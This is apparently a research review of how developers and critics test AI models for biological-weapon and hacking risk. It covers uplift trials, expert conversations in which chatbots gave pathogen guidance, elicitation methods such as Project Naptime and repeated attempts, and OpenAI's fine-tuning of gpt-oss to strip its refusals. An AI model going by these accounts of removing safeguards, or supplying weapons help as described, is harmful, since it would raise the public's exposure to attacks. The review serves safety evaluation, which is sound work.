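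A separate complaint was that, after the extra training on virology papers, the danger in the model's answers might come from the papers and not from Meta's release. The authors replied that motivated attackers would train a model this way too, since it could spare them the work of digesting the literature. They also reported being surprised that this training had not appreciably improved Spicy's answers.

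If that is right, the training did not inflate the result, but an attacker who copied this step would have gained nothing from it. Critics objected that the revised paper stated the finding without showing the comparison behind it. Some also found the finding mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a developer could leave hazardous virology out of a model's original training without others cheaply putting it back. A single round of training that cost about $20 is weak evidence for that, and OpenAI later made a far more determined attempt with gpt-oss.

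Gopal and colleagues acknowledge that publications and online resources contain enough to map several feasible routes to the virus. Their critics conclude that the published information is the real source of the risk, and that the same reasoning would count against any good search engine. The authors answer that they never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere. People routinely ask models for things they could look up, because a model explains them simply and in one place, and they argue that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". Several participants learned within hours that obtaining the virus would be feasible for somebody with suitable laboratory skills.

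This is the most interesting reply because it concerns how many people would try rather than how many would succeed. Human trials can hardly measure such an effect, since they recruit people and tell them to try. The hackathon couldn't measure it either, so the claim remains plausible but untested.

In these exchanges, the critics wanted evidence on two points, because a model adds to the risk only if it supplies something attackers cannot easily get elsewhere and the lack of that thing is what stops them. Many people who doubt the danger think attackers are stopped by a lack of practical skill, which no text can supply.

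### RAND's questions to Llama 3.1

The first version of *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (June 2025), a paper by Brent and McKelvey published by RAND, challenges recent claims that current models pose minimal biosecurity risk. Brent and McKelvey held dialogues with Llama 3.1 405B and two closed models, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about recovering live poliovirus in a laboratory. They judged that all three gave accurate instructions and guidance, and that the test case was relevant to other viruses.

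Meta had based such a claim for Llama 3.1 on its trial. The two findings can both be true, because Meta compared plans that people wrote with and without the model, whereas Brent and McKelvey checked whether the model's guidance was correct. Correct guidance may add little if people can find it elsewhere or cannot carry it out. The dialogues also don't measure how much releasing Llama 3.1 added to the risk, since two closed models succeeded at the same task.

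Most of the argument concerns tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. Brent and McKelvey think that developers' safety assessments rely on it too heavily as a barrier. Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia explains their reasoning in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026). They define tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people cannot easily articulate, so any piece of it that somebody puts into words is no longer tacit. They then divide the supposedly tacit skill into separate capabilities, such as acquiring materials and performing procedures, and argue that a model can give guidance on each.

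Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out a bomb attack in 2011. He had no real scientific training, learned mostly from online sources, and worked alone through a long and technically difficult project. His notes show that he had to choose between alternatives, adapt to what he could get, and deal repeatedly with unexpected problems, rather than simply follow instructions. Brent and McKelvey assert that this chemistry was considerably more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses. His success is evidence that such skill can be learned without a teacher.

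The case is good evidence that an untrained person can sometimes manage demanding technical work. It doesn't show how often such people succeed, because those who gave up left no comparable record. Skill in chemistry also may not carry over to work with living cells. He did all this without a language model, so his success is evidence of what a persistent person could achieve with the internet of 2011. The stronger that evidence is, the less an attacker seems to need a model. The case therefore weakens the reassurance that developers draw from the need for tacit knowledge, but it doesn't support the claim that models increase the risk.

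### Whether laboratory skill can be put into words

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, argues the opposite in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She objects to definitions that reduce tacit knowledge to tips nobody has written down yet. Some personal skill is unconscious, so even the person who has it could not describe it, and others acquire it only by working alongside that person for a long time. Teams also develop knowledge that no single member holds and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

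Her historical evidence comes from the Soviet weapons programme. A facility in Kazakhstan received extensive protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon that another institute had designed, yet took five years to produce it. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the original institute came to work beside them. Even then, they needed years of experiments to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions.

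Professional staff with state resources struggled despite having full written instructions, which is strong evidence that instructions can leave out a great deal. But the Soviet Union had a large programme to produce finished weapons, and a small group might attempt something far less ambitious. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that even a small group would need many different skills, because an agent must still be made into a weapon and can fail at any later stage. The Norwegian and Soviet staff did not have a patient adviser available at every step, so neither case settles what would happen with one.

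In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay from the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera agrees with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that delicate laboratory work depends on muscle memory and hands-on mentorship. SecureBio's scientists are less confident that this is a barrier to misuse. In October 2026, drawing on about 60 years of collective laboratory experience, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four coauthors argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills. On that view, some laboratory skill may well be impossible to teach in words, but an attacker could choose a project that doesn't need it.

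So far, each camp can cite the recent trials. Hong and colleagues warn that high scores on written tests may overestimate how much a model helps in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues interpret their computer-based results as a sign that models are lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge.

In the Active Site laboratory trial, novices with AI models did no better than novices with the internet alone. SecureBio and RAND researchers later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, including on basic choices of material and method. The trial's result is usually attributed to the novices' lack of tacit knowledge, but some may have failed because the advice was wrong, whether or not they had the skill to follow correct advice.

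The same analysis found that the accuracy of advice had risen between mid-2025 and 2026. This matters for open-weight developers who rely on the trial, because wrong advice becomes less of a barrier as models improve, while a lack of manual skill might remain one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that a novice cannot recognise a model's errors, but that inability protects the public less as models make fewer errors. Nobody has yet shown that novices with the more accurate models finish the work, so the reanalysis weakens one piece of evidence for a skill barrier without proving that the barrier is low.

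### The case that the evidence is immature

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published research and found it young, often speculative, and limited in method and openness. The group included academics and staff of Cohere and Mistral AI, two companies that publish model weights, so it had commercial ties to the subject. The funder of the 2023 exercise also had a position on the subject.

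The earliest of the four language-model studies they tabulated had the same flaw as the Llama 2 exercise. Students without scientific training asked chatbots about causing a pandemic, but no group used the internet alone. Soice and Esvelt, who co-wrote that study, later worked on the Llama 2 exercise with Gopal. The other three studies did compare models with the internet. RAND and OpenAI ran two of them, and Anthropic reported the third for its Claude 3 model.

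Peppin and colleagues summarise all three comparisons as showing a non-significant increase in risk. However, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without full details, and the reviewers themselves marked the statistical significance of that result as unclear. The other two trials could both have missed a moderate effect. The review still concludes that access to information through current models does not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. The studies are too weak to support that conclusion or to justify alarm, and the conclusion is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' complaint that the field's methods are immature.

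The review is more persuasive on what a good study must examine. An attacker has to form a plan, obtain materials, produce an agent, test it and release it, and better information may help with only some of these steps. Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that linked information from a model to success at the later stages. They asked researchers to study the whole chain, with clear controls and realistic conditions. The Active Site trial has since done part of this for laboratory work, using newer models than any in the review.

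### What an expert can establish by asking

Specialists have continued to question models, though these are now mostly closed. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) gathered more than a dozen of their conversations with models. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a model before release, said it answered dangerous questions he had not thought to ask. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT geneticist who co-wrote the Llama 2 paper, shared conversations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 2023, he had used ChatGPT's instructions to collect the unassembled components of a dangerous pathogen, which a colleague took to a meeting at the White House.

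Such demonstrations can refute a developer's claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge or will refuse to share it. One accurate answer is enough, without a control group. They can also uncover a specific weakness in time to fix it. Google said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious of the questions put to them. With an open-weight model, the expert has to find the problem before release.

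It is much harder to show that a model's answer would change who succeeds than to show that the answer is accurate. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what someone would need to act. OpenAI said that one of Esvelt's examples did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. A specialist can vouch that an answer is accurate, which answers part of Sanderford's objection. But a specialist also asks better questions than a novice would and discards mistakes almost without noticing, so the conversation can make a model look more useful than it would be to a beginner.

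Secrecy makes these judgements hard to check. Gopal and colleagues kept their checklist private and offered further chat logs only on request, while Relman could not name the model he had tested. The secrecy is justified because publishing the details could help an attacker, but readers must take the experts' word for how complete or unusual an answer was. The New York Times eased this problem by showing the conversations to seven other specialists. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the suggested strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". That confirms the quality of the ideas, but Hanke was not comparing them with what a determined person could find through a search engine.

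Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of trying to make a toxin for an attack. An investigator said the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information that was already online. The case suggests that would-be attackers do use these tools, which some sceptics had doubted, but it does not show that he got further with them than he would have without them.

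Several specialists worry more about trained people than about novices. Jens Kuhn, who once worked in a high-security American laboratory, said the logistical advice in some conversations could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, doubts that an amateur could build a virus but is concerned about experienced people using AI. Such people could recognise a model's errors and already have much of the practical skill that novices lack. An expert's demonstration is therefore better evidence of how a model could help other experts than of how it could help beginners, although it does not measure how much experts would gain.

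## Tests repeated with better tools and more attempts

Developers also run tests without human participants, giving a model a fixed set of problems and counting how many it solves. These capability tests are easy to repeat and, unlike a specialist's conversation with a chatbot, allow direct comparison between models. But a low score is hard to interpret, because the problems may have been too difficult for the model or the testers may have withheld something it needed.

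A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails a problem might solve it under other conditions. Most people can multiply two eight-digit numbers, but would fail if they had to answer at once and without paper. Attackers may give a model better tools or more time, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot stop them. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list adequate elicitation among the assumptions behind safety tests, and they think nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions well. They want regulators to make developers state and defend them.

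### Meta's exploit tests and Project Naptime

The best-known example began in April 2024 with a set of cybersecurity tests from Meta. In *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) gave models programs of about 100 lines, each with a security flaw, and asked for an input that would exploit it. They generated the programs at random so that no model could have memorised the answers, and made sure that every problem had a solution. The models included Meta's own Llama 3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

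Several sets of problems concerned memory safety. A program with memory errors may let an outsider overwrite its data or crash it. Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow problems, one of these sets, and none did well overall. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, thought Meta had made the tests unrealistically hard. Meta gave the model the whole program and told it to answer without giving any reasoning, whereas a human researcher would test a hypothesis, see what happened and try again.

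In June 2024 the researchers reran two sets of problems with a system called Project Naptime, which let models reason at length and take up to 16 steps per attempt. A model could browse the code, run calculations in Python and watch the program in a debugger. The system automatically checked whether an attempt had worked, so the researchers could allow several fresh attempts and count a problem as solved if any succeeded. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results, with 1.00 as a perfect score.

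| Conditions | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption | Advanced memory corruption, easy shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 | Not tested |
| Meta's prompt, one attempt, rerun by Google | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| The same with more reliable crash detection | Not tested | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42, with crash detection | 0.32, with crash detection |
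| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow problems, tools and room to reason helped far more than repetition. On the other set, better crash detection doubled the score although the model was working exactly as before. Naptime added little to a single attempt there, and the large gain came from combining it with repeated attempts. (Glazunov and Brand's summary gives the earlier score for this set as 0.24, apparently the best result of any model in Meta's paper, but GPT-4 Turbo's own score was 0.16.)

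As the last column shows, a test can also overstate ability, so a score is a reliable lower bound only if the successes are genuine. Some of the generated programs contained an unintended weakness that made them easy to crash. After Glazunov and Brand removed this weakness, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

The researchers did not test any Llama model. They chose models known to use tools well, and they left out Mistral's models after failing to make them work reliably with the system. The rise from 0.05 to 1.00 was therefore measured on a closed OpenAI model, and Llama 3 might have gained much less. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.99 on the buffer overflow problems, but OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 0.21, hardly more than the 0.19 it scored when the researchers repeated Meta's prompt 20 times. Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to 0.72 when the researchers added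 one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

### Whether Meta's reasoning was wrong

Stein-Perlman, of AI Lab Watch, cites this case as an example of poor elicitation. Stein-Perlman considers the model not dangerous but faults Meta for inferring this from its low scores.

Meta had also written that models had some way to go before performing well on its tests, but within two months this proved false for GPT-4 Turbo. Meta's claim about real attacks held up better. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models still needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to a security researcher's daily work. Much of that work is finding the right place to look in a large system, whereas Meta's problems were tiny programs that always contained a flaw.

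A perfect score on such problems is therefore weak evidence of danger, but a low score could have been good evidence of safety, because a model that cannot exploit a 100-line program even with all reasonable help is unlikely to exploit a real one. Stein-Perlman is right that Meta's scores could not support that conclusion, because Meta had not given its models that help.

Stein-Perlman somewhat overstates Meta's claim by describing the company as having ruled out dangerous abilities. Bhatt and colleagues wrote only that disruption was unlikely, and said they had not set out to evaluate models comprehensively. No one reran the tests on Llama, so the episode shows that Meta's method could miss a large ability, but not that it missed one in Meta's own model.

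*Cybench* (2024) gave Llama and other models 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions and let them run commands on a Linux machine. Llama 3.1 405B solved 7.5% of the tasks and Llama 3 70B solved 5%, compared with 17.5% for the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Each model had only one attempt at each task, with at most 15 steps, so these scores are also lower bounds. Still, they fit the view that Llama posed little danger as an autonomous hacker in 2024.

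*Cybench* also suggests that adding tools doesn't help every model, so good elicitation means finding the set-up that suits each one. With three attempts per task, a more flexible way of typing commands raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10%, perhaps because it handled the extra complexity poorly.

Meta's next round of tests, in July 2024, came after Google's Project Naptime. Wan and colleagues cited Google's result but still used a single prompt for their exploit problems and left tools to future work. They treated Llama 3 405B's lead of more than 20% over GPT-4 Turbo on these problems as incremental progress.

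Weak elicitation can hide differences between models even when every model faces the same handicap. In Google's tests on the buffer overflow problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored 0.01 with Meta's prompt and one attempt. With Naptime and one attempt, they scored 0.04 and 0.40, a tenfold difference. A developer who claims that a release adds nothing to existing open models therefore also needs good elicitation.

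Meta did give Llama 3 search, retrieval and code tools in the chemical and biological trial. Wan and colleagues also had the model attack a simulated Windows machine on its own, choosing each command based on the previous result. Over 85 runs it found open services and sometimes identified weaknesses, but every attempt to exploit one failed. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried more advanced prompting and that an attacker with better agent software might do better. The elicitation criticism applies most strongly to the exploit problems and hardly at all to the chemical and biological trial.

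### What repeated attempts add

Bhatt and colleagues did put each problem to a model several times, but they averaged the scores. The average measures how well a typical attempt goes, while an attacker may need only one attempt to work. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

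1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A developer could therefore truthfully report a 5% success rate on a problem that an attacker using the model would probably solve in an afternoon.

The formula assumes that a failed attempt does not change the odds of the next one. The benefit also depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that hacking often meets both conditions. An intruder who gets in knows it, and someone attacking a file on their own computer can return to the same starting point as often as they like. But an attacker may get only one real attempt at a target that reacts to failure, such as a login page that locks an account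 after several wrong passwords.

Recognising success is harder in biology. A user with 20 different answers to a laboratory question may not be able to tell which is right without doing the experiments. Beam's perfect score with three tries at each design problem therefore overstates how useful it is to anyone who could not pick out the correct attempt.

The formula also works only for a single problem, not for a model's average score on a test. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 on the advanced memory problems with Meta's prompt, crash detection and one attempt. The formula would turn that into a score of almost 1 after 20 attempts, but the actual score was 0.42. The model could solve some problems nearly every time and others almost never, and more attempts do little for either kind. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same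 pattern in mathematics problems and in attempts to get past models' refusals. The chance of failing any one problem fell exponentially with more attempts, but the average improved much more slowly because of a few very hard problems. Testers therefore need the success rate for each problem, which developers seldom publish.

Wei and colleagues measured how much a small budget could improve an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. The model began with a success rate of 58% on 36 problems from a hacking contest for high school students. With less than $36 of computing and no help from a stronger model or a human expert, they raised its performance by more than 40% relative to that starting point. Letting the model revise its own instructions after each failure worked better than simply repeating attempts. The cheapest gains depended on being able to start again, so they would be smaller against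 a target that reacts.

### Testing open models in 2025 and 2026

Testers could once justify short runs because most models soon got stuck and extra time rarely changed the result. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that this changed with models released around November 2025. AISI worked with the security firm Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit on each run from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60.

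In separate tests on simulated networks, AISI found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million produced gains of up to 59%, and that making this change took no particular technical skill. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used limits of 5 to 30 million tokens, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits, and let a model submit up to 999 answers per run.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a score that is still rising when testing stops as "a lower bound, not the ceiling". Extra computing does not always help, though. On a test of health questions, every model's score stopped rising within its usual budget. The gains are largest where a model can check its own work, as in programming and hacking, so these findings do not necessarily apply to biological risk.

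A developer could fairly object that a critic can always ask for one more tool or a longer run. Wei and colleagues offer a workable stopping rule, which is to increase the number of attempts and steps until the score levels off, and to publish the evidence that it has. Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. An ability that is very expensive to bring out may matter little to most attackers, but for an open-weight model that cost can fall after release while copies remain in circulation.

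Government testers now apply much of this to open models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 had ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. If its true success rate is one in ten, a test with a single attempt would miss this ability nine times out of ten. The network had no active defenders and the test had no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack repeatedly. However, a criminal with no particular target can move on to another company.

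For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American centre CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers, as an attacker could. It tested the model on multi-step exploit tasks, an area in which Z.ai had reported no results. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, which could have lowered its scores, but GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. The set-up affected even ordinary tests, as the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

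Developers' own practice is less consistent. Reflection AI, for example, used untuned software in Beam's cyber tests. Better elicitation can also support a developer's case. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches, but it produced no verified solution on the firm's harder set of problems. That failure is much better evidence of a real limit than a low score from a model that had to answer immediately and without tools.

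## Tests on fine-tuned versions before release

Attackers can use better tools and more attempts to bring out what an open-weight model can already do, but they can also retrain it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill and incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated attackers are a concern. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, recommends that developers consider the range of versions others could make, and treats adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. In 2024, developers usually tested only the version they were about to publish.

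### The version of Llama 3.1 that Meta tested

Three days after Meta released Llama 3.1, the Center for AI Policy called Meta's testing "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system" in its article *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024). As far as the Center could tell from the technical report, Meta had looked for catastrophic risks only in the safest version of the model, which it had carefully trained to avoid dangerous behaviour. The Center saw no evidence that Meta had checked whether the model could help with biological weapons once somebody removed its safeguards.

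Zvi Mowshowitz made much the same point in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, a newsletter article from the same week. He argued that people testing for uplift need a version without any safety training, because attackers will have one. Ideally, he thought, testers should also be able to fine-tune it and connect it to agent software. He would give Meta's finding of "insignificant uplift" partial weight if the participants had used a deliberately unsafe version, and none otherwise.

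Mowshowitz still thought it more than 99% likely that Llama 3.1 405B was safe enough to release. This confidence came from experience with other models of similar ability, not from Meta's tests. Mowshowitz doubted that the tests would have caught a danger or that they much influenced the decision to release. Meta had also published the base model, which had not been through safety training. An attacker who started from that version would have no refusals to remove, though it would be less convenient to use than the chat model.

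Joshua Saxe, who worked on Meta's cyber tests, defended the company in a social media reply to Jeffrey Ladish. Ladish's research group, Palisade, had found that it could strip the safety training from the smaller Llama 3 70B in minutes for about 50 cents. Saxe said he respected the concern and that Meta had "showed our work" by publishing its security tests and a paper about them.

That paper partly answers the critics. In one test, Wan and colleagues had "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3, which were not trained to refuse, try to persuade simulated victims to compromise their own security. They used these versions so that they would not mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Human judges rated Llama 3 405B's persuasiveness at an average of 2.62 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. The Center's description was therefore too sweeping if it was meant to cover Meta's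 cyber work.

The paper is less helpful about the other cyber tests. For the exploit problems, Wan and colleagues used the ordinary instruction-trained models. They describe the results of the hacking trial and the simulated network attack as "without guardrail mitigations", but by guardrails they mean separate filters such as Llama Guard, so refusals trained into the weights may still have been in place. They also acknowledge that they did not fine-tune the model for the simulated attack and that someone who did might have more success.

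Meta based its "low risk" assessment for chemical and biological weapons on a different trial. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the tools the teams had but does not specify whether their version of Llama 3 had been trained to refuse. Meta's separate red-teaming focused on attacks through prompts. The Center was right that Meta had shown no evidence of testing an unsafeguarded version for biological risk, but its suspicion that Meta had used the safeguarded one remains unconfirmed.

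Whether the teams used a helpful-only version of the model could change what the result means. If their version refused as often as the ordinary Llama 2 had in the 2023 exercise, a team planning a fictitious attack might have gained nothing from it, even if the model was capable of helping. Meta had a helpful-only version in July 2024 and understood why testers should use one, so it could have stated in one sentence of its report which version the teams used.

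### OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss

A year later, OpenAI researchers made the critics' argument themselves. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observe that recent open-weight developers had estimated harm by measuring how often a model refuses unsafe requests, citing Meta's Llama 3 report as an example. They object that this method examines only the released version. They set out to build the most dangerous versions of gpt-oss-120b that they could, test them, and keep them private.

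The researchers first defined the attacker as a group with technical expertise, good systems for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful answers), the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This group could give a finished model a great deal of further training, but could not build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers then played this attacker using OpenAI's own training software, which is probably better than what most real attackers would have.

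In the first stage, they removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They also checked that its score on a general science test held up. Without this check, they could have damaged the model without noticing and underestimated how dangerous a careful attacker's version would be.

The researchers next trained a version for biology. Earlier work at OpenAI had shown that web access raised scores on biological risk tests, so they trained the model to use a browser while it reasoned. They also trained it on specialist questions from public and internal collections. Early results showed that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they wrote exercises for that skill.

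The researchers trained a separate version to specialise in hacking, using 264 problems from hacking contests. They gave it a Linux machine with security tools and a browser, but blocked websites that contained solutions. They reserved the professional-level problems for the final test.

Finally, they compared the results with those of other models and, where available, human experts. The most important comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. If o3 is below High, and gpt-oss is no more capable than o3 even after hostile training, then gpt-oss should be below High too. This argument works without OpenAI saying exactly where the threshold lies, but any mistake in the rating of o3 carries over to gpt-oss.

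Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They did not fine-tune these three, which exaggerates any lead gpt-oss had and so makes a finding of "no large lead" more credible.

### What the extra training achieved

The biology version improved substantially. The table compares it with the experts and the other models on OpenAI's four main biology tests.

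| Test | Experts' reference score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% or 80%, depending on the method | Between the two | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
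| TroubleshootingBench: mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The first row best illustrates what the critics of Llama 3.1 had in mind. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI released scores zero on this test because it refuses to answer. The same model outscored the experts after its refusals were removed and it was trained further. A developer that tested only the released version would have missed this ability entirely.

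SecureBio ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned versions did about as well as o3 on these tests, although Wallace and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model as falling below o3 overall. The fine-tuned versions also averaged three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's comparison.

They attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. An attacker therefore probably would not need a seven-figure budget to get much of the benefit. The finding also suggests that a smaller developer that can't repeat the whole experiment could learn a good deal by testing a version without refusals and with good tools.

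The hacking version hardly improved on the original gpt-oss. It scored slightly higher on professional-level contest problems, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. No model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. The first stage of training added nothing because the original model had never refused these tasks. The browser also helped little, since the trained model did not try it in 74% of attempts and found helpful information with it in only 4%.

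The researchers also looked at repeated attempts, using a variant of the usual formula for at least one success in k attempts:

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

The added term α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat the same failure. The smaller α is, the less each further attempt improves the chance of success. Fitting this curve to their results, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought so many attempts would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

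In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without substantially advancing what open models could do. In the original abstract, they wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they instead wrote that the results led them to believe the net new harm "is limited".

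### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method before it finished the experiment. METR (2025) published an account of its review that October. The account is the most detailed outside review of the experiment, but OpenAI limited what METR could review, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. It says OpenAI's approval process did not alter its conclusions but led to one material edit. In discussing OpenAI's capability thresholds, METR had referred to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI regards its drafts as confidential and asked METR to remove the reference, so readers cannot tell what changed.

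The task was also narrow. METR's recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, improve the elicitation or add tests, and be achievable within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or advise on whether to publish the weights. It read a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. It then questioned the researchers at a meeting.

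OpenAI received the advice before it ran the main experiments on gpt-oss, when it could still change them, whereas most outside critics see only a finished report. METR made 17 recommendations: seven on elicitation, six on additional tests, one on mitigation and three requesting information. It marked six as urgent.

| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA scores are reliable | Corrected a version that had overestimated performance and retested every model | Implemented |
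| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures containing deliberate mistakes | Implemented |
| Show how scores change with more computing per question | Published a chart for one biology test | Implemented |
| State the assumed attacker's computing, expertise and data | Described the attacker in the paper | Implemented |
| Distinguish refusals from lack of ability | Reported separate results for a version with only its refusals removed | Implemented |
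| Publish and justify clear criteria for High capability | Explained the purpose of ProtocolQA but published no criteria | Partly addressed |

METR reports that OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted 8. The difference may be the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented. OpenAI did much less about the rest, and by METR's count it carried out only 2 of the 6 recommendations for additional tests. OpenAI set a deadline of 14 business days, which may explain some of the shortfall.

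The review makes the experiment more credible. METR suggested specific ways the first design might understate the danger, and OpenAI addressed several of them, including by giving the model extra training in the skill on which its reassurance depended. But METR never said that the model was safe to release or that it fell below the High threshold, so OpenAI cannot fairly cite the review as support for either claim.

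### One laboratory test and an unpublished threshold

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of how well a model finds mistakes in laboratory procedures, because o3 had already exceeded the expert reference scores on the other three biology tests METR considered. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss had also beaten the experts on ProtocolQA, OpenAI would have had no test left on which experts were clearly better. Its decision to release the weights, which it could never reverse, might therefore have depended on the ProtocolQA result.

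A test of 108 questions is limited evidence for that conclusion. For a model that answers about half of them correctly, the choice of questions alone gives a 95% margin of error of roughly nine percentage points either way. The reference score came from 19 scientists. As METR noted, an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so the scores could change for reasons unrelated to the models.

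OpenAI's results are stronger than this might suggest. On ProtocolQA, the models scored below the median expert's 42% as well as the 54% reference. OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, which uses procedures from experts' own lab work that were not available online, and every model scored below the reference there too. That test is even smaller, with 52 questions, and its reference score is the 80th percentile of 12 experts, so two or three people largely determine it. Still, gpt-oss scored below the reference on both tests of practical problem-solving, even after the researchers had trained it specifically to do better.

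Another reviewer advised removing ProtocolQA from the thresholds, arguing that it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it provided a safety signal no other test did. OpenAI has not said whether a model must beat the experts on every test to count as High, or whether a high score on any one of several tests is enough. If every test is required, keeping ProtocolQA, which models fail, makes High harder to reach. If one is enough, keeping it can only make the assessment more cautious.

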